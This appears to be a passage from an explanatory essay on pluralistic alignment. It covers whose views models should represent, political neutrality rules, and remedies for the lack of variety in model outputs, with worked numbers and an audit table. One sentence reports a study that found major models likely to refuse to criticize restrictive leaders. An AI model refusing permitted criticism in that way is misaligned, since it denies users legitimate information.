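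They also point out that harmful views are often popular. About 30% of adults worldwide believe that raising a child properly requires physical punishment, and in some countries a majority do. A locally faithful model would have to accommodate that belief. Some of their other evidence is weaker. In surveys they cite, roughly nine in ten people in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt said that getting a job through personal connections was common, and 68% of Europeans agreed that bribery or connections were often the easiest way to get certain public services. The respondents were describing what they think happens, and many may wish it didn't.

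Any rule that admits views according to their support has the problem that some harmful views are popular. A 10% threshold would admit support for physically punishing children but exclude the harmless idea of shared homes for old people.

Kazeev and Phan do leave room for pluralism. They think models should adapt freely to conventions such as language and date formats, and should respect legitimate tradeoffs between values, for which they consider Overton pluralism "highly appropriate". Care for ageing parents is one such tradeoff, because they regard advice that ignores a culture's reliance on family in old age as incompetent. They would not accommodate views that violate the floor, and they specifically object to using distributional pluralism to reproduce the exact frequency of misogyny in a population.

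Defenders of pluralism accept some limits too. Sorensen and colleagues note that a distributional model would express harmful opinions as often as people hold them, and suggest restricting it to reasonable answers. The two sides disagree about priority. Kazeev and Phan want developers to set the limits first and openly, and complain that the field treats limits as secondary to representation.

Drawing the line is harder than either side's general position suggests. Critics say that the floor reflects Western values. Kazeev and Phan reply that each part of it can be checked against something other than opinion: accuracy against reality, competence against results, honesty against what the model itself represents as true, and lawfulness against whether rules apply predictably to everyone. They say that values such as gender roles have no outside benchmark. They count a value as a legitimate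 tradeoff if no benchmark shows one side to be correct and both sides are compatible with the floor.

That test seems to admit more than they intend. The belief that women should obey their husbands may involve no factual error, lie or crime, and by their own account no benchmark can settle it. Excluding it requires a moral principle, such as equal rights, that the floor does not include. In *When Constitutional AI Outpaces the Technology*, Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues recommend that Anthropic anchor its undefined ethical terms in human rights law, including the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which would supply such principles. This would protect minorities regardless of their size, though people who reject parts of that law would still see it as someone else's values.

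### Answers that depend on chance or on the person

A model that accurately represents a population's opinions can still be unfair to the person who asks it for advice. Suppose a brother and sister separately ask the 70/25/5 model where their mother should live, and both describe the same circumstances. There is a 44.5% chance that they get different recommendations. Each recommendation is a random draw from strangers' opinions and reflects nothing about the family. This randomness matters much less when a researcher uses the model to simulate a survey, because nobody acts on a single reply.

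Tailoring answers to each user removes chance. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* treats personalization as a kind of steerable pluralism, in which the model adapts to one user's values. If the brother believes that children should take their parents in and his sister doesn't, each would get advice that suits them. But they have to make the decision together, and each might have heard only the case for their own side.

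*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) favors one source that everyone trusts over separate sources that rival groups trust, though it acknowledges good arguments for AI designed for advocacy. In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, Stray (2025) proposes "maximum equal approval" as a test for such a source. On a controversial topic, as many people as possible on each side should agree that an answer fairly includes their perspective, and the percentage who agree should be the same on every side.

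Stray's test gives a small side as much weight as a large one. Suppose one side makes up 70% of the population and the other 30%. If 90% of the larger side and 50% of the smaller approve of one answer, and 75% of each side approve of a second, the first wins on overall approval, by 78% to 75%, but Stray would choose the second. People judge whether an answer includes their view, so an answer can pass the test without telling them what they want to hear. The test helps people with a rare view only if someone counts them as a side, and *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* concedes that people may disagree about who merits inclusion.

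Tailoring also risks stereotyping, because users often don't state their values. Kazeev and Phan suggest filling in missing context from a user's location, language or earlier messages, or, preferably, by asking. If 90% of people in a country favor taking parents in, a model that assumes this of every user there will be wrong about the other 10%, whose preference is atypical for that country and who may already face pressure from relatives to conform. Sorensen and colleagues warn that broad labels hide differences among the people they describe, and suggest considering several attributes together. That may not be enough, since even a full life story did not make the simulation of Koreans described earlier more accurate.

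A rule that separates style from substance would reduce the risk. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which explains the company's published rules for its models, describes such a rule. A model can adapt its tone to hints in a conversation, but only an explicit instruction can override the defaults of truthfulness and objectivity. OpenAI's reason is that users should be able to see a change in factual stance. This protects people from a model silently guessing their views, but those whom the default doesn't suit have to ask for something else.

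### Who chooses the population and the limits

Every form of pluralism requires decisions, and for distributional pluralism the first is whose opinions to match. Suppose 90% of people in one country and 20% in another believe that adult children should take in their parents. If the two populations are the same size, the combined figure is 55%, and a model that matched it would be off by 35 percentage points in both countries. Sorensen and colleagues ask whose opinions a general assistant such as ChatGPT should match, but leave the question open. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* lists several studies that specify a kind of pluralism but not whose views it should reflect.

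*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) argues that a model cannot avoid taking some position on a political topic, since even inaction can favor a side, but that developers can approximate neutrality. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) traces these ideas to the political philosophers John Rawls, who thought institutions could not have a neutral effect on which ways of life flourish, and Joseph Raz, who thought neutrality could be a matter of degree. It also lists eight approximations from the earlier paper, including refusing to answer, presenting the reasonable views, being open about a model's leanings, and relying on a range of different AI systems. Relying on a range of systems is less promising than it would otherwise be, because different companies' models give such similar answers to open-ended questions.

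Developers currently make most of these choices, and two of the largest have published theirs. Anthropic wants people across the political spectrum to see Claude as fair. By default, Claude should avoid volunteering political opinions, represent several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus, and make the best case for most viewpoints on request. Businesses that build products on Claude can turn this balance off, for example for debate practice. OpenAI likewise makes objectivity the default and lets users and developers change the model's point of view within safety limits. Its *Sharing the latest Model Spec* adds that models should avoid steering users with an agenda. These rules combine elements of Overton and steerable pluralism. They are goals, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully meet them.

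Both companies recognize that their rules involve value judgments. OpenAI writes that models often face questions with no single morally correct answer that everyone accepts, and that greater intelligence would not settle them. Anthropic admits that its approach is not fully neutral, and aims for judgments that "wide swaths of relevant stakeholders" can feel reasonably comfortable with. Like Sorensen and colleagues' definition of a reasonable answer, that standard favors values that many people share. *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?* (Pourdavood, 2026) raises a related concern that models may take on the cultural perspectives of the particular groups who write such documents.

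Governments also want to influence what counts as fair. In July 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission asked for public comments on a proposed policy statement about AI systems that answer questions, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Seeks Comments On Alleged Political Bias in AI Chatbots* (2026). The same month, ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) reported on a study that found major models were likely to refuse to criticize restrictive leaders around the world. Government limits on what models may say could protect some minorities and silence others.

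Involving the public is one way to make the choices more legitimate. Kazeev and Phan value this but warn that majorities have often endorsed discrimination. They add that "aggregate preference" in practice means the preferences of the raters a company happened to hire. In one consultation, OpenAI asked participants to rank four possible replies to each prompt, then compared their rankings with those of a model applying the company's rules. Such a comparison can reveal where the rules differ from what people want. But if a company then adopts whatever most participants prefer, people with atypical preferences will have as little influence over the rules as they have over a pooled reward model.

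## Choosing a remedy and checking what it restores

Some remedies need only a different prompt, so people with no say over a company's rules can still change what its models give them. Others need software that tracks many outputs, and the most thorough need new training, which is usually up to the developer.

### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang and colleagues, who traced some of the lost variety to typicality bias, also proposed a workaround that any user can try. In *verbalized sampling*, the user asks for several answers and a probability for each, instead of a single answer. With their ready-made prompt, the user asks the model for five responses, each with a numeric probability, sampled either from the full range of possibilities or only from responses with a probability below 0.10. The user then adds the request, such as a short story about a bear.

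The method changes the request, since a tuned model will still give its most likely reply. When the request is for a coffee joke, that reply is one stock joke, but when it is for five jokes with probabilities, the reply is a list. Zhang and colleagues argue that such a list comes close to the range the base model learned. For example, when Claude Sonnet 4 assigned probabilities to the 50 US states, they closely matched how often each state appears in a large collection of web text, while direct requests kept producing California and Texas.

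Verbalized sampling produced poems, stories and jokes that were 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as those from direct requests, measured by embedding distance. Larger models gained more than smaller ones. Zhang and colleagues also report that, after preference tuning, the method recovered 66.8% of the base model's diversity, compared with 23.8% for direct requests. Those two figures come from a single model, the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3, on the task of continuing poems.

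Some of the benefit comes from just asking for a list. Human raters scored pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar). For jokes, asking for several at once raised the average from 1.83 to 2.93, and adding probabilities raised it only slightly more, to 3.01. For stories, the plain list made almost no difference (2.74 to 2.76), but adding probabilities raised the average to 3.06.

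The model writes the stated probabilities as text, and they can be wrong. For example, the small Zephyr model's supposedly improbable stories were mostly no less predictable than its ordinary ones. More varied texts may also contain few new ideas, as Schaeffer and colleagues found with other prompts. Because the method aims at the base model's range, a view that few people write about online will stay rare in the list even if many people hold it.

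### Choosing with a random string

*String Seed of Thought* (Misaki and Akiba, 2025) works around a model's inability to pick at random by having it write a random string and then calculate its choice from that string. Suppose the model should answer A 70% of the time and B 30%, and it writes "q7Zk". The standard computer codes for these characters are 113, 55, 90 and 107, which add up to 365. If a final digit from 0 to 6 means A and any other means B, 365 gives A.

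The string doesn't have to be perfectly random, because biases shrink when many characters contribute. If each character's code is odd 70% of the time, independently of the others, the sum of ten codes is odd 49.995% of the time. This advantage disappears if the model uses only the first character, which Misaki and Akiba observed in one model.

When they asked GPT-4o for heads 30% of the time and tails 70%, its score again matched that of always giving the likelier answer. With the string, GPT-4o came much closer to the target, and DeepSeek-R1 did about as well as a real random number generator. The method also made answers to open-ended requests more varied. Out of eight answers to the same prompt, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 4.70 different ones without the string and 6.19 with it. Raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1 achieved over half of this gain (5.57), with similar usefulness scores. *String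 Seed of Thought*, a summary by the researchers' employer, Sakana AI, reports that the method beat the alternatives in all six prompt categories, but the paper's figures show ties in two.

Models with fewer than about 8 billion parameters may get the arithmetic wrong. For most open-ended requests, DeepSeek-R1 listed some options and used the random string to pick one, so the string could not produce an idea missing from the list. The string also contains no information about what the user wants.

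### Stating the preference

Someone who wants an unusual answer can ask for it. For example, a distressed person who writes "please just listen" gives the assistant information that no sampling method can supply. But relying on such requests leaves the extra work to the people whom the default suits worst.

Post-training may make models worse at adapting to a person. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) gave models a task description and examples, such as one person's earlier survey answers, and had them predict the next answer. Post-trained models were significantly less accurate than base models in 35 of 76 comparisons and more accurate in seven. The drop was often small. For example, Gemma 3 12B's accuracy on an international survey of values fell from 42.1% to 40.4%.

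The larger change was in confidence. The base version of Gemma gave the person's actual answer a typical probability of about 22%, and the post-trained version gave it about 2%, so the post-trained model was far too sure of its wrong guesses. These results suggest that users with unusual preferences should state them outright instead of expecting a model to infer them from a few examples. The tests involved predicting answers, so they don't show that models ignore plain requests.

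### Banning favorites and getting new ones

Another common approach is to forbid a model's clichés. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* tested this in a study of 20 models and 44,782 stories in four languages. Its main measure is the probability that two characters drawn from a model's stories share a name. The researchers split this probability into matches on names already common in the model's ordinary stories and matches on other names.

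Banning each model's 20 favorite names cut matches on those names from 7.0% to 0.2%. Matches on other names rose from about 0.3% to 1.4% as new favorites replaced the old ones. Gemma 3, for example, named 44 characters Hemlock. Overall, the ban still removed more than three quarters of the repetition, but it also made the names less natural. The share found in official name records fell from 52% to 20% in English and from 43% to 9% in German.

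One model, Llama 3.3, got worse. It had given characters proper names in only 12% of its stories, but the list of banned names seems to have prompted it to name them, and it used "Zorvath" 78 times.

Keeping a running count of names worked better than using a fixed list. The model writes a story with placeholders and proposes five sets of names with verbalized sampling. A program then rejects any set containing a name that has become too common and picks the most probable remaining set. The overall chance of a match fell to 0.4%, and 44% of the English names were real. Most of the improvement came from the placeholders and the five proposals, which cut repetition by 89% without the count. The method used 3.3 times as many tokens as ordinary writing, and the study did not show that the plots became more varied.

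Suppressing the outputs a model overuses also doesn't help the model follow a person's own preferences. A user who wants a hero called Elias is worse off if the software rejects the name.

### Training on broader examples

Developers can instead train a model on the range of answers they want. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* tested four models with 2 to 4 billion parameters on three opinion surveys. For each question and demographic group, the researchers calculated

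match ratio = chance that two model answers match / chance that two people's answers match

A ratio of 1 means the model is as varied as the group, and a higher ratio means it is too uniform. Three of the models started with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, and the fourth started close to 1. After about 3,000 examples of people's answers, all four were within 10% of 1 on every survey.

Training on too few examples can make matters worse. The model that started closest to human variety reached a ratio of 2.2 on one American survey early in training, before it recovered. Matching people also sometimes means reducing variety. When the researchers repeated the test with computer programs, two of the models initially wrote more varied programs than people do, and fine-tuning reduced that variety.

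The paper proves that the gap between the two chances of a match can't exceed the square root of the KL divergence between people's answers and the model's. A model that closely imitates a population must therefore have about the right variety, but a model can also have the right variety while favoring the wrong answers.

Karouzos and colleagues' results suggested that examples from more sources could restore variety. *Spectrum Tuning* applies this idea on a larger scale, training on more than 40 data sources, including surveys, poems and random numbers. Each training example contains a task description followed by many answers in random order, and the model learns to predict each answer. Because any of several answers could come next, the model does best by giving each one its proper share of the probability.

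Sorensen and colleagues applied this to three base models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. Asked for 100 answers to tasks with many correct ones, the new models gave an average of 36.7 different valid answers. The ordinary post-trained versions gave 11.7, and the base models, which often failed to answer, gave 5.8. Sorensen and colleagues also made 21 comparisons between the new models and their base models on unfamiliar datasets, most of them about people's answers. The new models matched the real distribution better in ten comparisons and worse in one.

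The content of the examples mattered as well as their format. With 3,900 training examples, the broad data gave 21.8 valid answers, compared with 12.7 for the same number of examples built around ordinary skills. But the resulting models were weaker than ordinary assistants on general tasks and often ignored instructions such as a five-word limit. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of model may need to be combined or chosen between for each use.

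### Changing the goal of preference tuning

To avoid preference collapse, Xiao and colleagues propose *preference matching*, which replaces the KL penalty with a reward for improbable answers. Training maximizes the average of

r(y) − ln π(y)

where r(y) is the reward for answer y and π(y) is the tuned model's probability of giving it. The average of −ln π(y) is the Shannon entropy, so the second term rewards variety. The best solution gives each answer a probability proportional to exp(r(y)). If the score for apples exceeds the score for oranges by 0.85, the model says apples 70% of the time, whatever it said before tuning.

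With real text, this goal produced gibberish from one small model, OPT-1.3B. Nearly all possible strings of tokens are meaningless, and rewarding improbable text encourages them. Xiao and colleagues therefore applied the new term only to replies that were reasonably likely under the starting model and kept an ordinary KL penalty for the rest. For Llama-2-7B, this reduced the mismatch between the model's preferences and the reward model's from 2.23 to 1.57, where 0 is a perfect match. But the reported entropy also fell, from 1.05 to 0.79, so the closer match did not increase variety by that measure.

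Even an assistant that matches the reward model perfectly can misrepresent the population when there are more than two answers. In the distress example, with the second choices assumed earlier and each pair of replies compared equally often, a preference-matched assistant would give advice 40% of the time, listen 46% and leave the person alone 14%. Listening gains because everyone who doesn't rank it first ranks it second, as it did in the Borda count.

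*Distributional preference learning*, proposed by Siththaranjan and colleagues, addresses the disagreement that a single score hides. The reward model gives each answer a range of scores, for example a bell curve with its own mean and standard deviation. The developer can then calculate

r² = variance of the answers' mean scores / (that variance + average variance within the answers' ranges)

A low r² suggests that hidden context strongly affects the raters' choices. r² was 0.89 for comparisons based on helpfulness, 0.77 for those based on harmlessness, and 0.53 for the two combined. Another version of the method gave 0.53 for the harmlessness data alone, so a developer needs a comparable dataset to interpret r².

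The method can show that people disagree about an answer, but not who they are. Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest examining answers with wide ranges or penalizing them as a precaution. The penalty could hurt the low-income college applicants. If grant information is worth 10 units to 20% of applicants and nothing to the rest, its mean is 2 and its standard deviation is 4. A cautious system that ranks answers by the first percentile of a bell curve would score it at about −7, well below the score for content worth 1 unit to the other 80%.

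Chakraborty and colleagues propose protecting the worst-served group directly. They learn a separate reward for each group and then train one model to maximize

lowest average reward of any group − β × KL(tuned model, starting model)

This *max-min* goal works well when one answer can satisfy everyone, like the short, positive film review that the pooled reward failed to produce, but badly when people want incompatible things. For the people in distress, if only the desired reply counts and there is no KL penalty, the model does best for the worst-off group by giving each reply a third of the time, the mix that suits only 33% of people. The result also depends on how developers draw the groups, and someone with an unusual preference within a group gets no special protection.

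Personal reward models avoid this compromise by scoring answers for one user at a time, but they need to know what that user wants. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests this with pairs of answers that are equally good in general and differ only in how well they meet a particular user's needs. Leading reward models struggled to pick the answer that suited the user better. Guessing inaccurately can be worse than treating everyone the same. In the distress example, a model that guesses each person's wishes has to be right more than 60% of the time to do better than advising everyone. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that a model with well-calibrated confidence could act when it is sure of a user's preference and ask when it isn't.

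### Checking the result

The right check depends on the failure that the remedy is supposed to fix:

| Failure | Possible remedy | Check |
|---|---|---|
| A model repeats a few ideas | Verbalized sampling or a random string | Count distinct ideas of acceptable quality against a matched baseline |
| One cliché fills many outputs | A running count across outputs | Look for new favorites and unnatural replacements |
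| Answers don't match a population | Fine-tuning on that population's answers | Compare the share of each answer with new respondents' answers |
| Tuning exaggerates a majority preference | Preference matching | Compare the share of each viewpoint with people's first choices |
| A single score hides disagreement | Distributional preference learning | Compare r² with similar data and examine disputed answers |
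| One group is served much worse | Max-min training | Report every group's satisfaction, as well as the average |
| A person doesn't get what they want | A stated preference, a question or a personal reward model | Ask that person |

Suppose a developer audits an assistant for the hundred people in distress. At first, it gives advice 95% of the time, listens 4% of the time and leaves the person alone 1% of the time. After fine-tuning, the figures are 60%, 30% and 10%, which exactly match the population's preferences. The next table compares the assistant before and after fine-tuning with some alternatives, and gives each one's total variation (TV) distance from the population's proportions.

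| Assistant (advice/listening/left alone) | Effective number of replies | TV distance | People who get what they want |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning (95/4/1) | 1.3 | 0.35 | 58% |
| After fine-tuning (60/30/10) | 2.5 | 0 | 46% |
| Right variety, wrong replies (10/30/60) | 2.5 | 0.50 | 21% |
| Preference matching (40/46/14) | 2.7 | 0.20 | 39% |
| Max-min (equal thirds) | 3.0 | 0.27 | 33% |
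| Asks first, then complies (60/30/10) | 2.5 | 0 | 100% |

Fine-tuning makes the replies more varied and brings their proportions closer to what people want, but fewer people get the reply they want because the assistant still doesn't know who wants which one. People who want to be left alone get that reply 10% of the time instead of 1%, and people who want someone to listen get theirs 30% of the time instead of 4%. But advice-seekers, the largest group, get advice 60% of the time instead of 95%.

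Letting people choose would recover much of the loss. If the fine-tuned assistant showed everyone five independent replies, 88% of people would get at least one of the kind they wanted. Among those who want to be left alone, only 41% would, and they would have to read through the other replies to find it.

An audit therefore needs separate checks for variety, proportion and service to the individual. The auditor can measure variety from the model's outputs alone, but measuring proportion also requires a survey of the population. To measure service, the auditor has to ask people whether they got the reply they wanted, and report the results separately for those with atypical preferences. With random recruitment, the auditor would need about 1,000 participants to hear from 100 people who want to be left alone, and about 10,000 to hear from 100 people with a preference held by 1% of the population.
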